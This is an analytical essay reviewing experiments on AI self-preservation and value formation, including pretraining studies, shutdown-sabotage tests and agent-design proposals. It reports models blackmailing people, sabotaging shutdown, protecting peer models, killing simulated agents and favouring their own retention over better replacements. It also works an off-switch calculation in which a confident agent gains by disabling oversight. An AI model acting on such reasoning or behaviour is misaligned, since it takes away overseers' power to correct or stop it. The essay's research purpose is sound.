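Surveys cannot show how a model would have turned out if it had learned from different text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, using text that differed mainly in what it contained about AI. One model received ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, a filter removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. Two more received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems in difficult situations behaved either badly or well.

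Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned option was always one that would help with many different goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would generalise. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training:

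| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 and 18 percentage points. The filter left in most of what people have written about their own ambition and fear of death, so this reduction comes from how people write about machines. The remaining misaligned choices need not come from what people write about their own survival, because a model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The ordinary model chose it 45 per cent of the time, which may be only because it often did not understand the question.

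The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions they did not cover. The documents about misbehaving AI did not change the model's answers to those questions, so that set may have taught it particular answers rather than a general outlook.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. So post-training did not erase what the models had learned earlier. But the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can suppress bad conduct more easily if a model has already learned to recognise it. The harm from documents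 about misbehaving AI did persist when they were added only towards the end of pretraining.

This is the best evidence that text shapes a model's values, because the researchers changed the text and kept everything else the same. But the models were small, and they picked between two written options. Each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to random variation in training.

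### Blackmail in simulated companies

More capable models can act out a conflict instead of choosing from a list. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put 16 models from several companies into fictional workplaces where they faced replacement or a conflict over goals. Willison reports that models from every developer blackmailed people or leaked secrets in at least some cases. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in up to 96 per cent of runs, according to The Jerusalem Post. In a more extreme scenario, a model could prevent its replacement by letting an executive die. According to LawAI, DeepSeek-R1 did so 94 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted being replaced. Explicit safety warnings in the prompt did not eliminate such behaviour.

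The scenarios left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. Developers probably trained the models on much of the same human writing, so the variation in rates between models suggests that differences in post-training had a large effect.

Anthropic considered two explanations for the blackmail. Either post-training had accidentally rewarded it, or the model had picked it up in pretraining and post-training had failed to remove it. By May 2026 the company favoured the second explanation. It mainly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

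Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on situations very like the test reduced blackmail but did not improve conduct in a separate assessment. Training on documents about the company's published constitution for Claude, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, did improve conduct in that assessment, although the material looked nothing like the tests. Training a model to explain why some actions are better also worked better than showing it good behaviour alone. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test.

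The success of the stories fits the results of Tice and colleagues, but it doesn't prove that science fiction caused the problem, since stories about good machines might have counteracted it whatever its source. A score of zero can also be misleading. In a passage that skybrian-links quotes, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did.

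The wider problem persists. In case studies from the summer of 2026, Anthropic describes models that went against a user's instructions for reasons such as protecting another model. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports that models often protect others from shutdown without any explicit incentive. A model's need to keep running to finish its work does not obviously explain why it would save a different model. Human writing about loyalty offers a simpler explanation, though a model might also expect the other one to be useful.

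### When a shutdown interrupts a task

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported another kind of resistance. Partway through a series of maths problems, it told models that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less often.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had orders to finish the problems, and a shutdown would stop it from submitting its answers. The researchers counted anything except immediately going ahead with the shutdown as a failure to comply, even if the model only tried to save its work first. They ran 1,000 trials of each version:

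| What the instructions contained | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A warning that a shutdown might come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, with news that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| A shutdown request only after the task was finished | 100% |

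With the clearest instructions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied in every trial. An animal that fears death would not stop fearing it after learning which of two orders took priority. In the last row of the table, the models behaved like the imagined warehouse agent, which has no reason to resist once its work is done, rather than like an agent that values survival for its own sake.

That fits a habit learned from reward for finishing tasks, or reasoning about means, or confusion about what the user wanted. In 33 per cent of the non-compliant trials without a warning, Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. There were fewer non-compliant trials with a warning, but the figure for those was 89 per cent. Palisade's attempts to clarify the instructions worked less well than DeepMind's, and DeepMind got the same weaker result when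 it tried Palisade's wording. DeepMind acknowledges that the models may have a mild preference for self-preservation that this test is too noisy to detect.

A commenter on the post objected that "ambiguity" is the wrong explanation, because a model may well infer that avoiding shutdown would help with its task but give more weight to an explicit order. Another participant replied that the test shows only narrow instrumental reasoning, in which this shutdown would prevent this task, and gives no evidence that training has produced a general tendency to self-preservation. The first commenter answered that no general tendency is needed, because a model will resist shutdown in task after task, without any lasting wish to survive, if it can work out each time that staying on would help.

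Both accounts fit the figures, but the difference between them matters in practice. If a model's resistance depends on its current instructions, operators can overrule it by changing those instructions, as DeepMind did. A motive that the model carried from one task to the next might be harder to overrule.

### Deployed system or candidate

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for self-preservation in the advice models give. They gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company had to choose between the AI system it was using and a candidate replacement that scored up to 5 percentage points higher on average. Each model answered every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate. Its self-preservation rate was the share of scenarios in which it recommended itself both times.

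Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning had the highest, at 77.7 per cent. The next highest among the companies' own services was GPT-5.2, at 61.3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5 per cent. A model that answered at random would recommend itself both times in a quarter of the scenarios, so rates around 25 per cent mean little. It would also recommend the other system both times in a quarter of them, but Migliarini and colleagues found that the models did this extremely rarely.

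They also added sentences to the instructions of two versions of one model, Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before it answers:

| Added instruction | Brief reasoning | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
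| Put the company's interests first | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The unmodified version with extended reasoning varied by about 15 points between runs, so most of the changes in the last column could be noise, though the fall to 3.2 per cent is less likely to be. The version with brief reasoning still favoured itself in nearly a third of scenarios when explicitly told to accept replacement, whereas a clear instruction eliminated resistance in DeepMind's test.

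Migliarini and colleagues introduce the bias as a test of instrumental convergence, but the results fit that theory poorly. An agent that cared only about getting the job done would prefer a replacement that did it better, and the candidate was always better on average. If resisting replacement were a real means to an end, more reasoning should also have made that easier to recognise, but it reduced the bias in all three models where they varied the amount of reasoning. They warn that some of the reduction may have occurred because models detected that they were being tested.

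A more ordinary explanation is that the models were playing a part. A lawyer who argued for the landlord one day and the tenant the next would score just as badly. But when Migliarini and colleagues asked the models to judge as outsiders, the verdicts usually matched the ones they gave as candidates, so the inconsistency came mainly from models defending the system already in use. However, the models may have learned to do this from their training text, which includes many examples of people defending their own jobs.

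The low rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned to defer rather than to weigh the evidence. In a separate test with real systems' benchmark scores, it accepted replacement in at least half the trials for nearly every rival, and it sometimes accepted a weaker one.

### Agents that can starve

Unlike the tests described so far, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) mostly gave its agents no task. The agents moved around a grid in a simulated world, used energy with every step and died when it ran out. They could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially.

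Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents did so in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. When they added a sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not change.

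Masumori and Ikegami take the fall in GPT-4o's attack rate as a sign that its earlier aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. The fall could equally show that the model was following the story the prompt suggested. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 per cent of the time.

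The prompt also suggested much of the behavior the experiment was meant to detect. Agents learned from it that they would die without energy and that their possible actions included killing and reproduction. Replacing "kill" with milder words made little difference in preliminary tests, but an agent with no other instructions would still have to guess the world's purpose, and it would have an obvious guess from human writing about hungry creatures.

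In a further test, the agents had to fetch treasure. When the path was safe, all the models except GPT-4o-mini went every time. When the prompt warned that the path crossed a poisoned area that would soon kill any agent entering it, four of the eight models went in only a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went. An agent may have held back out of self-preservation or because a dead agent can't bring back treasure, and the experiment doesn't show which.

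### Which features of a situation matter

Most of these tests share a weakness. Misconduct is rare, so researchers often adjust a scenario until some appears. If they then remove the threat to the model and misconduct falls, the threat may not have caused the misconduct. They chose the original version because it happened to produce a high rate, and almost any change would have lowered it.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tried to avoid this. They built 11 simulated settings, mostly office work, and randomly varied 12 features of each while still adjusting the scenarios. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent reasoning about its goals. These included a threat to replace the model, human oversight, and whether misconduct would achieve anything. The other six included the date and instructions to consult humans. The team, from the UK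 AI Security Institute, collected 628,653 responses from 23 models and counted actions that people in the scenario would not have approved of, such as hiding a message that recommended switching the model off.

Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the variation in conduct. Giving a model a goal, or making its goal conflict with the humans', multiplied the odds of misconduct by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10 per cent to about 14 per cent. When either feature had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92 per cent of the time. This consistency across many models and settings partly addresses the worry about rewording. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. More capable models were not more strategic overall, although they seemed more sensitive to conflicts over goals.

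Whether misconduct would work made little difference to the models' behavior. This is one of the most useful results for deciding between the four sources, because an agent reasoning about means should care a great deal about whether a plan will succeed, while a model following a familiar story might not. Järviniemi and colleagues add that the details showing whether misconduct would work were often subtle, and that they do not know whether the models noticed them.

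UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* concludes that earlier demonstrations of misconduct were partly signs of genuine misalignment. But models can also behave differently under goal conflict for innocent reasons. For example, recent Claude models often failed to send an urgent email when their goals conflicted with the user's, but many of them had stopped to ask for clarification first.

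### Whether models have drives of their own

Most of these results fit Heylighen's description of models as having acquired preferences, since the models' behavior varies with their training text, their post-training and sometimes a single sentence in the prompt. None of the experiments shows that language models have evolved drives, because none traced a model's motives to a history of selection.

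The claim that machines without an evolutionary past would have no urge to survive is weaker as a prediction about behaviour. In simulations, several models with no such past have blackmailed people, killed other agents or argued for keeping themselves in service. Training on human text alone is enough for a model to learn such conduct. This does not show that the urge is deep or lasting, but a company could still lose a great deal if a model acts on it in a single conversation.

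The Claude results suggest that post-training can largely suppress this behavior, though it may teach deference instead. The evidence that resistance comes from reasoning about means is weaker. DeepMind found that resistance stopped once the task was finished, which supports this explanation, but some models ignored whether resistance would work or defended themselves against better replacements, which good reasoners would not do. The role of reward is the least certain, because none of these studies trained copies of one model with and without reward and then tested both for resistance to shutdown.

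### Separating imitation from reasoning

A better experiment would combine changes that these researchers made separately. Developers could train two sets of models from scratch on text that differed in how human and artificial characters reacted to the prospect of death or shutdown. The characters would usually resist it in one set's training text and accept it in the other's. After identical post-training, each model would work on a long task and learn of a planned shutdown. The experimenters would vary whether the task was finished, how good the replacement was, and whether resistance could succeed.

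| Situation | If models imitate survival talk | If models reason about the task |
|---|---|---|
| Task unfinished, worse replacement | Resist | Resist |
| Task unfinished, better replacement | Resist | Accept |
| Task finished | Resist | Accept |
| Resistance cannot succeed | Resist | Accept |

The middle column applies to models trained on stories whose characters fight shutdown. Imitation predicts much less resistance from the other models, while reasoning predicts the same pattern in both sets of models. Models might also have learned a lasting wish to survive from the text, which would look like imitation in this table. Experimenters could check for this by announcing some shutdowns in dramatic language and others as a routine line in a maintenance schedule. A model that was only continuing a story should react mainly to the dramatic announcements, whereas one that wanted to survive should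 react to both kinds, provided that it understood the schedule.

The experimenters would have to rule out conflicting instructions, which *How to design environments for understanding model motives* identifies as a common cause of results that look more interesting than they are. They would also need to check that each model believed what it read about its replacement and its chances of success. The models that Tice and colleagues trained were too small for long tasks, so the experiment would need larger ones, and training several from scratch would be expensive. The experimenters would also struggle to find enough human writing in which people do not mind dying, so much of the second set's text would have to be synthetic.

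## What each account implies for designing artificial agents

Developers must decide how to train and run artificial agents before anyone has settled where such agents get their values. Someone who thinks values come from selection will mainly want to control which agents people keep and copy, while someone who thinks agents learn their values will care more about what the agents read and whom they work with. If agents protect themselves because doing so helps with a task, developers need to examine that task.

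### Controlling what is selected

The fox breeders arranged every mating. The equivalent for artificial agents would be a rule that no agent can copy itself or start another agent without a person's approval. Selection would still act among the agents that people approved, so developers would also have to watch what they reward.

A company can reward persistence in its agents without noticing. Suppose it runs 100 agents, and every three months it replaces the 20 whose removal would cause the least disruption with copies of randomly chosen survivors. Ten of the agents keep records that nobody else can read, so the company never removes them. After the first removal, these ten make up 12.5 per cent of the 80 survivors, and copying survivors at random leaves that share about the same. The share grows by a factor of 1.25 every three months and reaches about 60 per cent after two years, even if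 no agent has any wish to survive. If the company instead gave every agent a fixed end date and chose which models to copy by the quality of their work, keeping unreadable records would bring no advantage.

Hendrycks suggests designing AI systems so that they need people in order to spread. He compares this to reef-building corals, which shelter algae and receive as much as 90 per cent of the organic material the algae produce. He offers the idea mainly as a way to gain time. He doubts it would last, because AI systems could work more efficiently without humans, and selection would favour any that escaped the dependence.

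Rewarding good conduct is also difficult. Hendrycks tells the story of a dog in Paris that received a steak in 1908 for rescuing a child from the Seine, then began pushing children in and rescuing them for more steaks. Agents can also game tests, as Volkswagen did when it fitted cars with software that lowered their emissions only during emissions tests. Hendrycks therefore wants protections inside the agent as well, such as an artificial conscience, a separate module that checks the actions an agent is considering and blocks unacceptable ones, whether or not anyone is watching. But the module can block only what it recognises as harmful, so it might miss a harmful plan whose individual steps all look harmless.

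He expects every safeguard to fail in some cases and recommends using several that fail in different ones. If three safeguards each miss one harmful action in ten, and their failures are independent, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if developers build all three from the same model, the safeguards may share its blind spots. In the worst case, they would together miss one in ten, the same as one safeguard alone.

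Hendrycks also proposes an AI Leviathan, a coalition of AI systems and people named after Thomas Hobbes's term. It might restrain a dangerous AI system much as Boehm's hunters restrained bullies. The coalition works only while no agent is stronger than the rest combined. For example, nine agents with 5 units of computing power each could contain a rival with 40 units, but not one with 50. The AI systems in the coalition might also collude against people, so Hendrycks does not want it to be independent of humans.

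All of this costs money, and a company that pays for it may lose business to one that does not. Hendrycks therefore urges companies and governments to cooperate to remove this pressure. He points out that the US aviation regulator approves aircraft designs before they enter service, and that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in 20 years. Treaties have also limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

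AI is harder to regulate than aviation or nuclear technology. Aviation rules mostly followed crashes, whereas Hendrycks wants AI rules to come before any disaster. Nuclear inspectors can look for large plants, but anyone who has a trained model can copy it like any other file, so a treaty could limit big data centres more easily than copies of models. If Boudry and Friederich are right that breeders can select for safety even under competition, developers need less cooperation than Hendrycks thinks. They would still have to find out which traits their customers reward.

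### Starting from mammalian values

Selection has also produced motives that people are glad to have, such as affection for their children, and some designers would like to build them into artificial agents. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, informally divide human values into three parts: values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural history. The mammalian part includes attachment, playfulness, anger and anxiety. They suggest giving an AI system a rough version of that part and letting it learn the rest by observing people.

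The proposal builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what an agent values from the agent's choices. Such a program needs some initial assumptions. One of the proposal's examples is a household robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious but does not know that the family loves it.

Suppose the robot thinks the dog is equally likely to be a companion or food, and that the owner is three times as likely to play with a companion as with an animal kept for food. Each time the robot sees the owner playing with the dog, the odds that the dog is a companion triple, so it needs five such observations to be 99 per cent sure. If it starts 95 per cent sure, because it assumes that mammals form attachments, it needs two. If it starts only 5 per cent sure, it needs seven. A better starting point therefore leaves less time for a disastrous mistake. But this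 advantage matters less than it did in 2016, because a language model learns from its training text that people rarely eat their pets.

A more serious problem is that Sarma and Hay treat mammalian values both as a first guess about what humans want and as the system's own starting motives. A robot needs to know that people get angry and defend their territory, but it does not need to do either itself. Mammalian motives also include those that lead lions to kill cubs. Copying all of these motives would give a machine evolved drives that it would otherwise lack, while a designer who copied only care and attachment would be choosing by human moral standards, not by biology.

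Defining human values as the preferences humans evolved to have would give AI systems something definite to study through evolutionary psychology. But evolutionary explanations are much easier to propose than to test, and people do not endorse all their evolved preferences. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors when sugar was scarce, and now it makes many people ill. An AI system that could explain exactly why people like sugar would still have to decide whether to give them more of it or help them resist it. The definition also leaves out much of what people were taught to value.

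### Evolving new moral agents

*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen 2023) proposes repeating the process of evolution instead of copying its results, by evolving programs in a simulated world with as little interference as possible. Gudmunsen thinks people need moral views from outside their species to correct their own biases. An agent that only follows its designer's views cannot supply them. In his view, such an agent does not count as a moral agent, because its actions trace back to the designer's choices.

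The world would need its own simple physics, detailed enough to represent something like cells, so that organisms could evolve abilities no programmer had thought of. It would also need features such as changing temperatures, or separate land and sea, to keep the organisms evolving. If a program generated 10,000 possible worlds, Gudmunsen thinks the designers should pick one at random, since choosing the one most likely to produce brains might already be interference.

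He expects simple cooperation to evolve first, followed by something like the emotions and social understanding of chimpanzees. Researchers could then find the parts of an organism's program that govern its moral behaviour and extract them as a "moral module". A second program would translate real situations into the terms of the simulated world for the module.

Gudmunsen admits that this would take a lot of computing power, and that human-like concepts have evolved only once on Earth. He suggests that a language model could supply the concepts. But the agent might then pick up human moral views along with them, which would undermine the independence that made the project attractive.

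He is also too confident that cooperation will evolve. He says game theory shows that cooperation is adaptive in any world with evolutionary forces, yet he notes elsewhere that simulated worlds with purely competitive rules produce organisms that do not cooperate. The unrelated robots that evolved to keep their food are another counterexample. Where cooperation does evolve, it mostly benefits the organisms' relatives and partners, and humans would be neither. Designers who left reproduction entirely to the simulated world would create the conditions in which both Hendrycks and his critics expect survival drives to evolve. That may be acceptable for research on organisms that never leave the simulation, but it is a poor way to make agents that will work outside the simulation.

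### Choosing texts and teachers

If agents learn their values, developers can influence those values through what the agents read. They can write a constitution, a document that sets out how a model should behave and why, and use it in training. The main example is Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. As the experiments with training text showed, such material can improve a model's conduct even in situations the text does not describe. Outsiders can also read a constitution and object to a sentence in it, which they cannot do with the numbers in a network. Testing is still necessary, because a model may learn what the document requires without acting on it.

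Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, doubts that anyone could make a machine ethical by programming principles into it. A principle about keeping promises does not specify when circumstances have changed so much that a promise no longer binds. People learn this from long experience. The objection is weaker against a constitution for a language model, because the model has already learned from a great deal of writing how people apply words like "promise" and "harm".

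Railton thinks machines should learn ethics much as children do. Children start out curious and ready to trust others, and become more selective as they learn who is reliable, which they couldn't learn if they trusted nobody at first. In a range of cultures, three- and four-year-olds also question an authority's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Railton suggests that machines could work alongside people as apprentices and learn to predict what those people will do. A self-driving car might learn in a crowded car park when to push forward and when to give way.

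Railton's evidence includes informal polls of his students about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers. About 80 per cent say one should pull a lever that diverts it towards a single worker, but about 75 per cent say one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Some psychologists attribute this to an aversion to killing with one's own muscles. So Railton asked about beckoning to a man on the far side of the track, who would step in front of the trolley and stop it with his body. Nobody touches the man, but 60 to 70 per cent still say one should not beckon. However, 70 to 90 per cent approve of waving the five workers off the track in a case where a bystander sees the gesture, steps onto the track and dies.

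Most of the students would also trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but not for pulling the lever or waving. Railton infers that people judge an act partly by asking what kind of person would do it, and rely on an understanding of character built from experience. If so, the judgments of a machine that only counted deaths, or only avoided physical force, would often differ from theirs.

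Learning from a community has risks too. Railton notes that as infants learn about social relations, they come to prefer what is familiar and, later, people from their own group. An agent that learned its norms in one company might treat the staff well and ignore everyone else, much as the tame foxes were friendly to people but snarled at each other. Railton thinks shared activities can help counteract such bias. Agents that keep learning from those around them are also easy to mislead. In the letter-naming game, a few stubborn agents could sometimes convert a whole group. A developer might therefore let agents pick up local customs, such as how formally to address a customer, but keep their norms about lying fixed.

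Good teaching may not protect a norm that costs money to follow, such as honesty among agents that bid for contracts, because customers may replace honest agents with ones that earn more. A developer who relies on teaching still has to consider which agents customers will keep.

Railton offers one reason to hope that ethics would be hard to remove. He suspects that ethical and intellectual abilities have a common source, so that damaging one would damage the other. People with psychopathy, for example, tend to have trouble paying attention and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves. He accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but says that exploiting a community is different from being able to build one. This distinction offers little reassurance if a machine can exploit a community that humans have already built. Developers could test Railton's idea by training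 a copy of a model to disregard harm to others and measuring which other abilities it lost.

### Whose values an agent should learn

An agent that learns from a society will learn that society's faults. Hendrycks points out that advanced AI built in the 1960s would have reflected the racism and sexism of the time, and might have preserved them. Opinion can also change quickly on new questions. When Railton first asked students whether a self-driving car should swerve into a wall and kill its occupant to save five pedestrians, 35 per cent approved. Several years later, 65 per cent did. If a company had fixed its cars' rule to match the majority view in the first poll, most students in the later poll would have disagreed with it.

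Hendrycks discusses a "moral parliament" as a way to avoid committing an agent to a single set of values. The agent simulates a debate among delegates for different moral theories and follows the result. If people think utilitarianism has a 40 per cent chance of being correct, and Kantianism and virtue ethics 30 per cent each, the theories get seats in those proportions and none has a majority. The utilitarian delegates might want to replace humans with digital beings that need fewer resources. The Kantian delegates would refuse, but might not care about making people happier. The two groups could agree to keep humans and make their lives go as well as possible.

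The result depends on who assigns the seats, because people in different countries would disagree about how likely each theory is. All three theories are standard in Western philosophy courses, so a Confucian who thinks a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep might have no one in the parliament to represent his view. If millions of agents learned from one constitution or consulted one parliament, they would share its mistakes, and there would be no differently taught agents to compare them with.

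### Drift among digital minds

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Robin Hanson argues that humans already have a problem of this kind. He says the world's cultures have become more alike, their norms change faster from within, and selection among cultures has become much weaker, so harmful changes can accumulate. He calls this plausible but not obvious. He regards falling birth rates as one result, and expects them to shrink the population and eventually halt innovation.

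Suppose four out of five random changes to a culture's norms make it worse at sustaining itself. If 100 separate cultures each make one such change, about 20 of them improve, and these may outgrow the others or attract imitators. If the whole world shares one culture, one such change will probably make it worse, and it has no better neighbour to copy.

Digital minds, by which Hanson means human-level AI systems or emulations of human brains, would get their norms from human culture and might inherit its drift. But he expects selection among them to be much stronger. If regulation allowed it, people could make digital minds faster than the economy could grow, so wages would fall to subsistence level, and poverty, disease or war could again destroy those that did badly. If digital minds were also free to form separate cultures, better adapted cultures could spread. Strict human control might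 prevent this, and humans and digital minds would then keep drifting together until the digital minds revolted. Hanson compares such control to slavery and considers the continued drift a neglected downside of AI safety work. He would let digital minds change their values about as much as humans would have changed their own, even if the change happened much faster.

There is still a good case for keeping control. In this argument, a well-adapted culture is one that lasts and spreads, but it need not be good to live in or beside. A culture might survive on subsistence wages because its members work without rest and abandon anyone who cannot work. Humans would have to compete with it, and Hendrycks expects them to lose.

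If people keep deciding which agents get copied, they can give agents more freedom later, but if they stop too early, they may never regain control. Hendrycks therefore advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades. He also advises against building systems that can suffer or that otherwise deserve rights. Avoiding such systems would answer the comparison with slavery, but only if developers could identify them.

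Developers could also keep control without making every agent alike, by letting groups of agents live by different norms for limited periods, comparing the results and deciding which groups to continue. Hanson could reply that human judges would choose the norms they already liked, so such trials would not correct the judges' own drift. This objection is fair, especially if a single company or government does the judging. Hanson and Hendrycks both worry about a civilisation stuck with its present mistakes. Hanson wants competition among cultures to remove those mistakes, but Hendrycks fears that it would also remove everything people value.

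### Limiting the scope of goals

An agent that people had bred for obedience and trained on admirable texts could still work out that it will finish its job only if it keeps running. Careful selection and teaching might make it less willing to act on that conclusion, but they would not remove the reason for it. Developers can weaken that reason by giving the agent's goal an end date, a spending limit and a point at which the result is good enough, so that the agent has less to gain from survival. The required level of certainty also matters. An agent that has to forecast tomorrow's rain can stop tomorrow, but it has a use for every computer it can get if it must be 99.9999 per cent sure of its forecast.

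Another approach is to keep the agent uncertain about what people want. Sarma and Hay report three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, it should start out uncertain about them, and it should learn about them from people's choices. This uncertainty can give a machine a reason to accept being shut down.

Suppose an agent has a plan that is worth 10 if people want it and −20 if they do not, and the agent is 70 per cent sure they do. If the agent prevents its operators from stopping the plan, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it leaves them able to stop the plan, and they do so only when people do not want it, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the agent does better by leaving its off switch working.

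This reason weakens as the agent learns more. Suppose the operators always stop bad plans but also mistakenly stop one good plan in five. At 70 per cent confidence, leaving them in control is worth 5.6, while going ahead regardless is worth only 1. At 95 per cent, leaving them in control is worth 7.6 and going ahead is worth 8.5, so the agent would do better to disable the switch. Russell says that the machine may never become completely certain, but in this example 95 per cent confidence is enough, and that confidence may be mistaken. Designers would therefore also want the agent to accept shutdown without weighing it against the value of its plan. DeepMind's clearest instructions achieved this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only in a short series of maths problems.

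Long projects are harder because an agent may delegate parts of them. Hendrycks warns that completing the parts may not achieve the original goal, and that the agents doing them may have their own aims. Similarly, in 2010 the US Department of Agriculture was urging Americans to eat more cheese while another federal agency urged them to eat less saturated fat. Limiting the main agent's spending achieves little if its helpers can spend without limit.

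### An agent with its own computing budget

Suppose a farmers' cooperative uses an agent to forecast crop disease during a six-month growing season. The agent receives 1,000 units of computing time a month and can save unused time, rent machines from two suppliers and start helper agents. In the third month, the staff find that it has saved 400 units and started a helper whose only job is to keep a copy of the main agent's program and records with the second supplier.

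This may be good management. Disease usually peaks in the fifth month, when the forecasts will need 1,500 units, so the agent should have at least 500 in reserve by then. A backup protects the farmers if the first supplier fails. But an agent that was trying to secure its own future might do the same things. Each account directs the staff to different evidence:

| Account | What the designers would check | What would favour this account |
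|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which earlier versions the cooperative kept, and why; who approves helpers and copies | Saving increased over successive versions when renewal depended on it, but not when the cooperative renewed versions at random |
| Transmission | The training text, the instructions, and any records from other agents | Identical copies save different amounts depending on whose records they read, and object when helpers spend too freely |
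| Reasoning about the goal | When the goal ends, what counts as success, and how good a replacement would be | The reserve follows expected need and shrinks when the staff guarantee enough time for the fifth month |

Selection could have produced the agent's habit of saving computing time if the cooperative had dropped every earlier version that ran out before the end of a month. The versions that saved most would have survived, whatever made them save. The current agent might then go on saving when it had no need to, as people go on eating sugar they don't need. Reward during training could produce the same habit in a single version, so the staff would need the training records as well as the list of versions to find out where it came from.

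If the agent learned to save, it may have learned from farmers' notes about storing grain for bad years. The staff could test this by giving one copy those notes and another copy the records of agents that spent everything each month.

To test whether an agent is reasoning about its goal, designers could tell a copy of it that a better forecasting system will take over next month. An agent that cared only about the forecasts would pass its records and reserve to the new system and close the backup, while one that valued its own survival would have a reason to keep the backup running.

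The staff would have to repeat each test several times and give the news in routine messages. The reserve may have more than one cause. If guaranteeing the fifth month's budget reduced it from 400 units to 150, the agent was probably saving 250 units for the peak, and the staff would still have to explain the other 150.

Some precautions make sense before anyone knows the cause. A person can approve every helper, and the whole budget can expire at the end of the season. The rule for unused time is harder to settle. If that time disappears at the end of each month, the agent has a reason to use it all, and the forecasts may fail when disease peaks. The staff could instead hold the reserve and release it on request. The agent would then have a reason to exaggerate its needs, so someone would have to compare its requests with the amount of disease farmers find in their fields.
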